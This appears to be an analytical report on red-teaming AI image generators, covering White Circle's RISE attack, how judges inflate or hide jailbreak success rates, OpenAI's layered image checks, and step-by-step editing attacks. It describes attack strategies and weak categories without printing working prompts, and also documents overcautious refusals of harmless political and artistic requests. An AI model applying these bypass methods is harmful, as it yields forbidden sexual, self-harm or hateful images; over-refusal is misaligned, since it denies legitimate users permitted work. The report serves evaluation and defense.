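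With that reminder in place, ChatGPT also refused harmless requests, such as pictures of politicians holding their own country's flag. It refused all 36 with GPT-4o, 22 with GPT-5 and 32 with GPT-5.1, or 83% overall. If one political request in 100 were an attempt to deceive, the reminder would block it, along with more than 80 of the 99 harmless ones.

Models would probably refuse satire even more often than pictures of politicians with flags. A satirist puts a real leader in an invented scene to make the leader look bad, which matches two of the reminder's three conditions. If the target is accused of extremism, the picture may well match the third. The reminder covers only realistic images, so a cartoon should be allowed, but a model that wrongly refuses to draw a politician with a flag can't be relied on to apply that limit.

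A developer might reply that satirists can draw their own cartoons, while a convincing fake can influence an election. Some companies have in effect accepted part of this argument. Midjourney did not support 17 of the 36 figures in the study, and Google's Nano Banana did not support 14. Both systems supported the American and Russian presidents but not those of South Korea and Taiwan, so users could mock some leaders and not others. Google's Nano Banana Pro was much more permissive. It produced pictures for 76.7% of undisguised requests, and the attack raised that only to 85.4%.

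It makes more sense to restrict pictures that could pass for evidence. OpenAI's rule on likenesses already takes a similar approach by allowing more in drawings than in lifelike pictures. Satirists who work with photomontage would still lose something, but their pictures are also the hardest to defend, because the caption that makes the joke clear can disappear when someone shares the image.

The improved LlavaGuard policy is closer to this approach than the reminder is, because it judges the finished scene. Its low false alarm rate on harmless political pictures is encouraging, but those are an easy test. Before relying on such a check, developers should also try it on cartoons, parodies and obvious photomontages, where wrong refusals are most likely and matter most.

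## A stricter test of how often bypasses succeed

An attack's success rate depends on the judge that decides which images count as successes. In a study released in September 2026, White Circle, a Paris company that tests and protects AI systems, labelled about 1,300 generated images by hand and compared the labels with the decisions of automatic judges used in earlier research. Its researchers also built an automated attack called RISE, which searches over general strategies rather than single wordings.

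Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) reports the best-known result, that OpenAI's image generators produced forbidden sexual images in 13% of attempts. Mustafa and colleagues had reported average rates of 51% to 72% for their five framings, but by a much looser standard of success.

### How a judge distorts the count

One of White Circle's test sets contained 189 pictures from attempts to get nudity out of DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator from 2023. The human labellers considered 53 of them (28%) explicit. The table shows how four automatic judges did on the same set. White Circle published the precision and recall, and the approximate counts are calculated from those figures.

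| Judge | Precision | Recall | Pictures flagged | Explicit pictures among them | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.67 | 0.08 | 6 | 4 | 3% |
| Q16 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 111 | 30 | 59% |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 120 | 42 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 | 55 | 37 | 29% |

A researcher who relied on NudeNet would have reported that 3% of the pictures were explicit. With InternVL2, an open model that interprets images, the answer would have been 63%. The pictures are the same in both cases. In general,

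reported rate = true rate × recall / precision,

so a judge with low recall hides successes and one with low precision invents them. Gemini's total comes out almost right because its errors nearly cancel. It missed 16 explicit pictures and wrongly flagged 18 others.

White Circle deliberately included many borderline pictures, so the set is harder to judge than an ordinary batch, and 28% is not the success rate of any attack. When violations are rarer, a judge's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags, as they can with an image check. If 10 pictures in 1,000 are explicit, and a judge catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the measured rate will be 10.7%, more than ten times the true rate of 1%.

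Automated attacks amplify a judge's errors because they keep whatever the judge scores as a success. If a judge misclassifies a beige dress as bare skin, the software will produce more beige dresses, and the reported success rate will rise even if none of the images are forbidden. White Circle attributes part of the high rates in earlier research to this effect.

A judge that works on one product can also fail on another. NudeNet had a recall of 0.55 on pictures from Leonardo.ai, a commercial generator that was much easier to attack, but only 0.08 on pictures from DALL·E 3 and 0.05 on those from Google's Nano Banana 2. This is probably because a well-protected product blocks the obvious violations itself, leaving the ones that are hardest to recognize. Researchers who validate a judge on an unprotected model may therefore overestimate how well it will work on a protected one.

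Even with a more capable model as the judge, the reported rate depends heavily on the score threshold researchers choose for counting a picture as explicit. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each picture between 0 and 1. In a larger set of 582 pictures, people labelled 216 (37%) explicit. A threshold of 0.7 would flag about 259 (45%), while a threshold of 0.8 would flag about 89 (15%). Two other models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave no usable score for roughly two pictures in five, often because they refused to assess them.

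*Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* reports that classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content in a large synthetic test set. White Circle used Gemini to sort the pictures in its own test and had people confirm the successful bypasses behind its main figures for nudity.

### Why earlier attacks fell to zero

White Circle then repeated several published attacks. Three of them, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, had reported success rates of 96% to 100% on open models. White Circle got 92% to 100% on such models, so its versions apparently worked, but all three scored 0% on DALL·E 3.

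The methods' own judges also found no successes on DALL·E 3, so bad judging can't explain that fall. The attacks worked on freely downloadable models but failed on DALL·E 3, a commercial product with several layers of safeguards. Success rates on open models are therefore a poor guide to what the public can get out of ChatGPT or Gemini.

The standard for judging success matters more for methods that were reported to work on DALL·E 3 itself. According to White Circle, attacks with published success rates of up to about 30% fell to nearly zero under its stricter standard. It attributes the earlier figures to poor judges, to software that learned to score well with those judges, and to prompts that worked only in a narrow set of cases.

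Part of the decline may have occurred because OpenAI blocked prompts that worked when the original researchers tried them. A test in 2026 can't show what DALL·E 3 would have drawn two years earlier, and White Circle notes that developers often patch prompts that once worked. An attack that scores zero today may therefore have succeeded as often as its inventors claimed when they tested it.

White Circle's versions of the attacks may also have been weaker than the originals. PGJ's prompts were not public, and GPT-4 now refuses to do the rewriting that PGJ requires, so White Circle used other prompts and another language model. It rebuilt MACPrompt from the published description. Repeat tests on open models show that these versions could bypass weak safeguards, but the originals might have done slightly better against strong ones.

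Even a faithful repeat that scores zero leaves some doubt. White Circle tested SneakyPrompt with about 200 prompts, and no successes in 200 independent tries would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 1.5%. A 1.5% rate would still matter for a product that makes billions of pictures, but it is far below the published 100%. Developers who planned their defenses around the old figures would have been preparing for the wrong attacks.

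### What the 13% measures

RISE did better than the attacks that White Circle repeated. These are the results for nudity with the best strategies it found:

| System | Success according to the automatic judge | Success confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% |

Human reviewers rejected about 45% of the apparent successes on DALL·E 3. White Circle's headline figure would have been nearly twice as high if it had relied on the judge it chose.

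The 13% rate applies only to DALL·E 3, although Infobae reports it for OpenAI's generators in general. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, a Swiss news report, gives it for a group of models that includes Google's. OpenAI had stopped offering DALL·E 3 to outside developers by the time the study appeared. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set the shutdown for May 12, 2026, and Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* confirms that the company removed the model from its developer service. GPT-Image-2, the newer OpenAI model in the study, had a quarter of DALL·E 3's rate.

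These rates are also per prompt. White Circle requested three images for each prompt and counted a success if at least one was explicit. The rate per image on DALL·E 3 could therefore range from 4.4%, if every successful prompt produced exactly one explicit image, to 13.3%, if every successful prompt produced three. If the three attempts were independent, it would be about 4.7%. Counting one explicit image out of three as a success is reasonable, since a real attacker can also try again, but it makes the figures hard to compare with OpenAI's tests, which count single attempts.

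White Circle allowed its searches 4,000 image requests for each of the three systems in the table, including 2,500 to find good strategies. An ordinary user would not make that many requests, and a developer that watches for repeated violations might suspend the account long before the search finished. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who is willing to make thousands of requests and is not stopped.

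Most people who make such images may not be that patient. Infobae cites a Google survey in which 20% of those who admitted making nudes with AI said they had done it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting. A safeguard that a determined attacker can beat may still discourage many of these people. This is a good reason to keep imperfect safeguards, but it no longer applies once someone shares a working prompt.

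The newer systems blocked some other kinds of images less reliably than nudity, so a developer that judged its safeguards by the nudity results would miss larger problems. For images of self-harm, White Circle estimated success rates of 47% on Nano Banana 2 and 11% on GPT-Image-2. The rate on DALL·E 3 was 0.9%, though a different language model wrote the prompts for that test. For hateful or dehumanizing images, the estimates ranged from 21% on Nano Banana 2 to 33% on DALL·E 3.

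Most of these other figures are rougher because people did not check every apparent success. White Circle multiplied the automatic judge's success rate by the judge's precision on a labelled sample. For hateful images from GPT-Image-2, one person labelled 30 pictures the judge had scored as clear violations and agreed with the judge on about 60% of them. The resulting estimate was 31%, but sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%.

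### Whether newer models are easier to bypass

OpenAI and Google released new image models after White Circle's original tests, and the company repeated its attack on them. In October 2026, EURweb published the following rates, which it took from Startup Fortune:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |

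Both rates more than doubled. The figures for the older models match those in White Circle's study, which makes it less likely that outlets introduced errors when they repeated the numbers. If White Circle tried about 500 prompts on each new model, as its confidence limits for the older ones imply, sampling error would rarely produce differences this large.

But each rate also depends on how good a strategy the search happens to find. When White Circle ran several searches of different lengths against a model on its own computers, the automatic success rates ranged from 3.7% to 5.6%. The highest rate was less than double the lowest, but rates may vary more on commercial systems, and a single search on each isn't enough to measure that variation.

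The comparison also depends on who judged the new pictures. According to EURweb, White Circle used criteria calibrated against human reviewers, but people may not have confirmed every success. If the new rates came from the automatic judge alone, they should be compared with the older models' automatic rates of 15.8% and 5.1%. The increases would then be about a third for Google and a half for OpenAI, and chance could plausibly explain at least OpenAI's.

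GPT-Image-2.5-Flare may not be the natural successor to GPT-Image-2 either. OpenAI released it alongside a sister model, Sunburst. The programmer Willison (2026) noted on release day that OpenAI recommends Flare for fast everyday images and Sunburst where precise editing matters most. Measuring Sunburst's bypass rate would help show whether the whole new generation is easier to bypass or only the faster model.

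According to Watson, White Circle offers two possible explanations for the increase, both unproven. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have put more effort into new abilities than into securing them. In the formula p = a × b × m, following instructions better would raise b, the chance that the model draws the forbidden content once the prompt has passed. If a and m stayed the same, b would have to more than double to produce these results. Weaker checks would raise a or m instead. White Circle could at least partly distinguish between these cases by trying the same prompts on both generations of models and recording whether the system refused the request, withheld a finished picture or drew something harmless.

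The result is awkward for OpenAI in any case, because it describes the safeguards for Images 2.5 as those of Images 2.0 with additions, which suggests the newer model should be at least as hard to bypass. The additions may have addressed other risks, such as deceptive photo edits, and White Circle's nudity tests would not detect those improvements.

Neither company has publicly responded to the findings, as far as the press reports show. Watson writes that OpenAI and Google did not initially respond to questions about the results from the technology site Ars Technica. White Circle told some AI companies about them through mutual contacts, according to Infobae, which doesn't name the companies. The lack of a response doesn't confirm the findings, since a developer might reasonably want to reproduce an attack before commenting. OpenAI has since begun recommending Flare and Sunburst models numbered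 2.6 to outside developers, so the October rates no longer describe its latest products.

### Who labelled the pictures

White Circle's own staff supplied the human labels. Even if they tried to be fair, they had an interest in labelling RISE's results generously and its competitors' results strictly. The comparison would be more convincing if the labellers were outsiders who did not know which attack had produced each picture.

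The labellers, who received little guidance, sorted pictures into no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit. Only explicit pictures counted as successes, so a suggestive pose or a vaguely nude statue didn't raise the rate. But the labels reflect how explicit a picture seemed to a few people, not whether it broke a particular company's policy. White Circle chose female nudity because it considers such content consistently forbidden, although OpenAI and Google both allow some artistic nudes.

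The researchers measured how well the labellers agreed with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For nudity, kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.57 depending on the system. If two people would agree on 60% of pictures by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 80%. That is enough to separate a rate of 13% from one near zero, but small differences between attacks could depend on who labelled the pictures.

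Agreement was lower for the other categories on DALL·E 3, with a kappa of 0.38 for self-harm, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. In the same example, a kappa of 0.24 corresponds to agreement on about 70% of pictures, only ten percentage points above chance. Whether a red liquid is blood, for instance, may depend on the rest of the scene. An automatic judge can't reliably reproduce a standard that people apply so differently, so part of the judges' poor performance in these categories comes from inconsistent human labels.

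White Circle also has a commercial interest in the results, because it offers businesses automatic jailbreak tests, guardrails and monitoring. Its founder, Denis Shilov, became known in 2024 for a single prompt that bypassed the safeguards of many AI models, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he built the company to meet the demand for better protection. In May 2026, the company raised $11 million from backers including leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind (Nolan, *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*, 2026).

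This interest affects some findings more than others. A company that sells protection has little to gain from showing that most published attacks no longer work, except that its own attack looks better by comparison. It has much more to gain from the claim that new models are easier to bypass, which also has the least published evidence.

Shilov wants governments to require independent evaluations, because the companies that build these systems also test them, publish the results and set the standards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the model card for Nano Banana 2, describes evaluations and red-teaming done with Google's own safety teams. White Circle would probably gain business from mandatory testing, though that doesn't make Shilov's argument wrong. According to Infobae, his colleague Dmitrii Kharlapenko adds that the field has no agreed minimum standards for measuring weaknesses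 in image generators. The range from 3% to 63% for the same 189 pictures supports his point.

### What secrecy costs and protects

White Circle has withheld the successful prompts and the strategies that produced them. It plans to release the attack software so that developers can repeat the tests. It also plans to release its criteria for judging nudity, graphic violence and self-harm, but is keeping the criteria for hate and suicide private.

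Without the prompts, outsiders can't repeat the exact test behind the 13%. They could run the software again, but it would find different strategies and probably get a different success rate. Nobody could then tell whether White Circle had miscounted, the developer had patched the product, or one search had been luckier. Outsiders also can't check whether many of the successful prompts are near copies of one another, which would make the 13% less informative than 60 or so separate successes.

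White Circle had the same problem with the unpublished prompts behind PGJ. Because it is withholding its own prompts, the next researchers will face a similar problem, though the promised software should make their work easier.

The argument for keeping the prompts secret is that anyone can copy them. If a prompt were published, users could repeat in seconds an attack that took thousands of tries to find, and they could try it on other products the same day. Publishing a strategy would be worse, because people could keep using it to write new prompts after a developer had blocked the first ones. Since the pictures include explicit nudity and self-harm, this danger easily outweighs the convenience of being able to repeat the test exactly.

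Releasing the software weakens this protection, since a capable attacker could use it to search for new prompts. The study ran its prompt-writing model on four Nvidia H200 data-center processors, although White Circle says the attack needs no cutting-edge infrastructure. The cost of such hardware would put off most casual users, but not a well-funded group.

By contrast, *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025) releases all of its test data and procedures, so anyone can check its results. But developers can also train their systems on the public prompts and then score well without becoming any safer against new ones.

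Controlled access would be a good compromise for the RISE results. White Circle could give the prompts and pictures to the affected developers and to an independent laboratory, which would relabel the pictures and publish its own count. The public would still have to trust the laboratory, but would no longer have to rely only on White Circle, which designed the attack, judged its success and sells the protection.

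## How OpenAI screens ChatGPT images and patches the gaps

Like White Circle, OpenAI evaluates its own work. With each major image model, it publishes a system card that describes the safeguards and gives its test results. The cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and Images 2.5 (September 2026) are detailed enough to show how much each safeguard contributes and where framing can still get past them.

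### What each layer can catch

Both cards describe a prompt check, then the image model, then an image check, but OpenAI changed some of these parts in ways that matter for framing. For Images 2.0, OpenAI screened requests with text classifiers. For Images 2.5, it describes using a language model instead, and also analyzing the prompt together with any uploaded pictures.

A classifier learns from examples which requests to block, so it may miss a request disguised in a new way. A language model can work out what picture a request would produce, which should help it catch requests that falsely claim an educational purpose or place a restricted detail in the middle of a long description of clothes.

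If a prompt with harmless wording produces a harmful picture, only the image check can stop it, because the harm first appears in the image. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that looked safe but produced harmful pictures. They found such prompts even for models with special safety training.

*When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) describes attacks on image editors that put the whole instruction inside the uploaded picture. A check of typed text alone would miss the instruction, but OpenAI's monitor also inspects the upload.

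OpenAI also trained the model in thinking mode to respond to a bad request with a safe picture, a method it calls safe completion. This works best when the request has an acceptable version. For example, a gory battle scene for a history lesson can become a battle scene without the gore. The model still has to recognize the problem, so wording that hides it from the model will defeat safe completion too.

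The image check can in principle catch forbidden content under any framing, as long as the content is visible. It does worse when the harm depends on how people will use the picture, though checking the prompt as well can help. Zhu and colleagues ran the open safety model Llama Guard 4 on 500 harmful pictures, mostly things like forged records and dangerous diagrams. It caught 14.6% of them when given only the picture and 43.0% when also given the prompt. The prompts in that study had clear harmful aims, and one with an innocent cover story might lower the catch rate instead.

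### The results for Images 2.0

OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to provoke violations and worked out which of the resulting pictures its checks would have stopped. In thinking mode, the first run produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to get enough data. These are OpenAI's results, with the overlap between the two checks worked out by subtraction:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
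|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image check | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Share of violations caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Share of all pictures that were missed violations | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The last row is the share of pictures that broke the policy times the share of those that the checks missed:

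standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.87%

thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.84%

The checks caught a smaller share of violations in thinking mode, but the model made far fewer violations, so the result was about the same. The catch rate probably fell because safe completion had already dealt with the most obvious requests, leaving the checks with the harder ones. The prompt check's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, which is consistent with the remaining prompts looking more innocent.

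OpenAI presents this as a different route to safety, but most of the violations that safe completion prevented seem to be ones the checks would have caught anyway. Per 3,112 pictures, standard mode produced 685 violations, of which 27 would have reached the user. Thinking mode produced about 208, of which 26 would have. Safe completion therefore prevented roughly 477 violations, but the number that would have reached the user hardly changed.

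It may still be worth having, because a user gets a picture instead of a refusal and the product depends less on the checks. The count could also have missed a modest improvement by chance, since 27 failures are compatible with a true average of about 18 to 39.

The standard-mode results suggest that violations the prompt check misses are somewhat more likely to get past the image check too. The image check missed 17% of the violations that the prompt check had passed and 11% of those it had flagged, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In total, 27 violations escaped both checks, compared with about 20 if the checks had made their mistakes independently. In thinking mode, the image check's miss rates were 24% and 22%, so there is little sign of the effect.

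All these results depend on OpenAI's automated grader, which passed 2,427 of the standard-mode pictures as safe. If 1% of those were violations that both checks had also missed, there would be 24 more failures, and the failure rate would nearly double. Judging each picture ten times reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't help if the grader consistently misreads a certain style.

### The results for Images 2.5

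OpenAI tested Images 2.0 and both Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Sunburst would have shown an unsafe picture for 1.09% of the prompts, Flare for 1.41% and Images 2.0 for 1.64%.

None of these differences is statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. If the models are equally safe, each should do better on about half of those prompts. With so few failures, the test could easily miss a real improvement. OpenAI did find that the new models drew safe pictures significantly more often. Sunburst did so for 77.0% of prompts and Flare for 79.4%, compared with 75.2% for Images 2.0.

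Images 2.0 failed on 1.64% of prompts here but on less than 0.9% in its own card. The most likely reason is that OpenAI changed the test prompts or the grading. Comparing the 2.5 models' rates with those in the older card would therefore wrongly suggest that safety had declined.

The results by category are more revealing. The table shows some of them for Sunburst, with the share of violations caught calculated as blocked pictures divided by blocked and shown pictures together:

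| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

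For sexual content, safety depends almost entirely on the checks. Only one prompt in ten led to a safe picture, so if a new framing got past the checks, the image model would probably do little to prevent an unsafe one. For political content, nine prompts in ten produced an acceptable picture without being blocked.

The checks performed worst on wrongdoing, missing more than a fifth of the violations. This may reflect the difficulty Zhu and colleagues found with forged records and instructional diagrams, which often look like ordinary documents. Educational framing suits such requests especially well because an instructional diagram can itself be the harmful product. When OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 could draw infographics about making dangerous biological substances, an expert judged a limited number accurate enough to potentially help a novice. OpenAI wrote a separate biological safety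 policy for images and applied it to all of the model's inputs and outputs.

The category results rest on very few failures. The percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, with one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. The apparent improvement on extremism, from 2.56% to zero, fits a single picture out of 39. (Exact multiples of these numbers would fit too.)

### Why an outside team found a higher rate

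Flare's 1.41% rate in OpenAI's test is far below the 7.8% that press reports attribute to White Circle. White Circle tested only nudity, so its figure is better compared with Flare's 1.04% rate for sexual content in OpenAI's test. This makes the gap even wider, with White Circle's figure more than seven times as high.

Part of the gap between White Circle's rate and OpenAI's comes from counting per prompt rather than per picture. If White Circle again allowed three tries per prompt, and the tries were independent, its 7.8% per prompt would be about 2.7% per picture, still two and a half times OpenAI's rate.

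Most of the rest is probably because OpenAI tested with a fixed set of prompts, while White Circle's software learned from thousands of responses and concentrated on what worked. A fixed set that contains known attacks also becomes easier to pass over time, because patching one of them improves the score even if a slightly different wording still succeeds.

The two teams also defined success differently, which could widen or narrow the gap. OpenAI's grader applied OpenAI's policy, which allows some artistic nudity that White Circle might call explicit. But White Circle ignored borderline pictures, some of which OpenAI's policy may forbid.

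They may not have tested the same safeguards either. White Circle tested the older GPT-Image-2 through OpenAI's API, with moderation set to "auto". If it also tested Flare through the API, some of ChatGPT's checks may have been absent.

OpenAI's and White Circle's results conflict on whether Flare is an improvement, and neither settles the question. OpenAI's rate for sexual content fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 1.04% with Flare, while White Circle's rose from 3.3% to 7.8%. But OpenAI's drop could be a change from four pictures to two, and White Circle's increase may partly reflect a luckier search or a more lenient judge.

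A fixed test is the right way to check that a new release hasn't brought back an old fault, because every model is tested on the same prompts. But it can't show what a determined attacker will find. For readers to judge that risk, OpenAI would also need to report an adaptive test and state the number of attempts.

### Making the model reconsider before it draws

*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step* (2024) studies a simpler predecessor of safe completion, in which users start with a harmless picture and change it in small steps until it shows something the system would have refused to draw outright. The researchers collected 120 requests that two OpenAI services and two Google services had all refused, and split them into 776 series of edits. The share of series that human reviewers judged successful ranged from 27.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 62.3% on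 GPT-4o. Most of the pictures were of written slogans.

The researchers blamed safeguards that looked at the latest message instead of the whole conversation, and at the wording instead of the picture it would produce. Their defense was to add an instruction to each request, telling the model to think before drawing. They tried three versions on 40 series that had worked on all four services. The table gives the share of attacks that each version stopped:

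| Added instruction | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the coming picture | 3% | 0% | 55% | 48% | 26% |
| Decide whether it is safe | 90% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 94% |
| Do both | 93% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

Having OpenAI's models describe the picture had almost no effect, because a model can accurately describe a forbidden picture and then draw it. The improvement came from asking the models to decide whether the picture was safe.

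The 97% probably overstates the benefit. The researchers chose series that had already worked on every service, and since the output varies between tries, some would have failed the second time without any defense. The results also include no harmless edits, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%. And the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new instruction.

OpenAI's figures provide a more cautious estimate for a related method. Thinking mode cut the violation rate from 22.0% to 6.7%, or by about 70%, on prompts that OpenAI had not selected for their success against the model.

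The 2024 paper also includes a small test of something close to amateur framing. The researchers chose 50 plainly worded requests that the services had refused, then told the model to act as a painter practicing in private. With this framing, three or four of the 50 got past each service. The framing appealed to practice and privacy but didn't ask for a crude style, so the test is only weak evidence about doodles. It does suggest that such a story had a small effect on those services, far smaller than step-by-step editing, which worked for at least 60% of the same requests.

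### How the kinds of patch compare

Blocking a phrase is the quickest patch and the easiest to get around, as small changes to the missing-photo prompt showed in June 2026. *RISE* (2026), White Circle's paper on its attack, helps explain why. In experiments on the company's own computers, software that improved individual prompts succeeded with 0.9% of them, while software that improved general strategies succeeded with 3.67%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large. One strategy can produce many wordings, so a developer who blocks them one by one is unlikely to catch up.

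Retraining a check or making it stricter covers many wordings at once. In another experiment, White Circle paired an open image model with OpenAI's moderation tool. On a lenient setting, 51 of 1,444 requests (3.5%) produced a picture that the automatic judge counted as explicit. On a strict setting, 3 of 1,550 (0.2%) did. But White Circle's own search still succeeded with nearly 5% of prompts on the strict setting, at three pictures per prompt. A stricter setting will also block more harmless pictures, which an attack test can't measure.

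Retraining requires examples of what the check gets wrong. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* generated 36,000 pictures to find some. It then used the failures to train a language model that rewrites prompts, which made evasion up to six times as likely. A developer who found the same failures before an attacker did could use them to retrain the check.

A developer can also rewrite the instructions for a reasoning monitor without changing the model. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a general safety policy, it caught 62.6% of their harmful pictures. More specific questions about content, harm and presentation raised this to 90.8%, but required an average of 1.57 model calls per picture instead of one. At 4 billion pictures a week, that would be over 2 billion additional calls a week.

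Asking for missing input costs legitimate users nothing, but it has no effect on prompts that don't depend on a missing photo.

Changing the image model itself takes longer, but the change applies however a request is worded and protects people who run the model without any checks. It is still only a partial fix. Ma and colleagues tried FLIRT, an older automated attack, on two versions of Stable Diffusion with extra safety training. By one judge's count, it succeeded 30% to 33% of the time, compared with about 50% on two models without that training. Other differences between the models may explain part of that gap.

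By monitoring accounts, OpenAI can suspend users and so limit how often they try. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, a user suspended after 20 tries has an 18% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. With 4,000 tries, success is practically certain. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines reasoning models with human reviewers and suspends some accounts when it detects a continuing pattern. Suspension does little against someone who copies a prompt that works the first time, and it could punish people who tried a viral joke without knowing what it would produce.

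Some pictures will get through all of this, and OpenAI marks its output so that others can identify it later. It used metadata and an invisible watermark for Images 2.0, and adopted SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, for 2.5. Watermarks can help expose fake photographs but don't address hateful drawings.

These patches work best in combination. OpenAI can block a dangerous wording immediately while it retrains the check on related wordings, then change the model in the next release. The risk is that OpenAI stops after blocking the wording because the reported prompt no longer works. Testing each patch against new wordings of the same request, as well as the original, would show whether it fixed more than the reported prompt.

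### What wrongful blocking costs artists

Neither card reports how often OpenAI's checks block harmless requests. The prompts in both tests were designed to break the rules, so the results show only how many violations the checks catch.

A classifier can achieve high recall by flagging many harmless images along with the explicit ones. White Circle tested a nudity classifier called Marqo on 64 pictures from GPT-Image-2, of which 21 were explicit. Marqo caught all 21, but *RISE* reports its precision as 33%, which means it flagged essentially every picture in the set.

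OpenAI comes closest to addressing this in its section on biological risk, which describes a test of the Images 2.0 monitor on 772 pictures. OpenAI reports that precision and recall were comparable to those of its text safeguards, but gives neither number.

Safe completion can fail people with legitimate requests, and these failures are harder to see. A medical illustrator who asks for an open wound may get a neat bandage and no explanation. OpenAI's test would count the bandage as safe, although the illustrator can't use it. OpenAI could also measure how well each picture matches the request, as He and colleagues did for copyrighted characters.

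In both cards, OpenAI describes moving from matching content against a list of categories to judging the risk of real harm. This may help artists, but it also changes what OpenAI counts as a failure, so its failure rate could fall even if the pictures stay the same.

Account monitoring makes wrongful blocks more serious. If a figure artist makes 200 requests a week and the checks wrongly block 5% of them, the account will show ten blocked nudes a week, which may look much like the record of an attacker testing the limits. A reviewer would need to see the pictures and the conversation, not just the count, before suspending the account.

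Developers who build on OpenAI's service have some choice in how strictly it moderates images. White Circle tested GPT-Image-2 with both "auto" and "low" moderation settings, so a drawing app for professionals could presumably use looser checks than a chatbot for the general public. That would suit artists better than a single threshold for everyone, provided the looser setting still protected real people and children.

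OpenAI could measure wrongful refusals with a set of legitimate requests from life-drawing teachers, medical illustrators, historians and satirists. The set should cover several styles, including crude drawings, because a check may treat the same subject differently in each. If 3,000 independent requests produced no wrongful refusals, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.1%. It already uses roughly 3,000 prompts to look for violations. A test that leaves out harmless requests can make a bad patch look perfect. The reminder that stopped every political attack in the study by Choi and colleagues would have passed any such test.

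### Google's and xAI's safeguards

Google mentions automated systems, human reviewers and internal red-teaming, while xAI's terms of service and acceptable use policy mostly cover what users may do. White Circle, citing Google and OpenAI among others, says that commercial generators' safeguards have multiple stages, are updated often and are not disclosed.

Outside tests allow a rough comparison. Zhu and colleagues sent the same 669 requests to generators from all three companies. They recorded how often each refused, and how often the pictures it did produce clearly fulfilled the harmful request, meaning that they scored above 4 on a five-point scale:

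| Generator | Developer | Requests refused | Pictures that clearly fulfilled the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 5.38% | 94.62% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI | 3.59% | 91.69% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 2.99% | 62.48% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 2.54% | 85.56% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | xAI | 1.05% | 78.62% |

GPT Image 2, OpenAI's newer model, refused most often, about five times as often as Grok. It was also the most useful to someone with bad intentions, because it followed the remaining requests so well. Taking both columns together, about 90% of the requests to GPT Image 2 produced a picture that clearly served the harmful purpose, compared with 78% for Grok and 61% for Nano Banana 2. Three AI models scored the pictures, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 300.

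A 5% refusal rate is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that its checks catch 96% of violations by Images 2.0, which apparently uses the same model. Zhu and colleagues may have reached the model through a service with fewer checks than ChatGPT. They also define harm more broadly than most image checks, which look for pornography and gore, and OpenAI's grader may have rated many of the same pictures safe.

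Google's own tools can also disagree sharply about what is harmful. Ma and colleagues used the small open model Gemma 3 and the commercial service SafeSearch as judges. FLIRT's attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 had a success rate of 50% based on Gemma's judgments and 1.3% based on SafeSearch's. Neither figure measures how well Gemini's safeguards work, since Google may use different checks there. A statement that a product has an image check is of little use until the developer also reports what the check catches and what it wrongly blocks.
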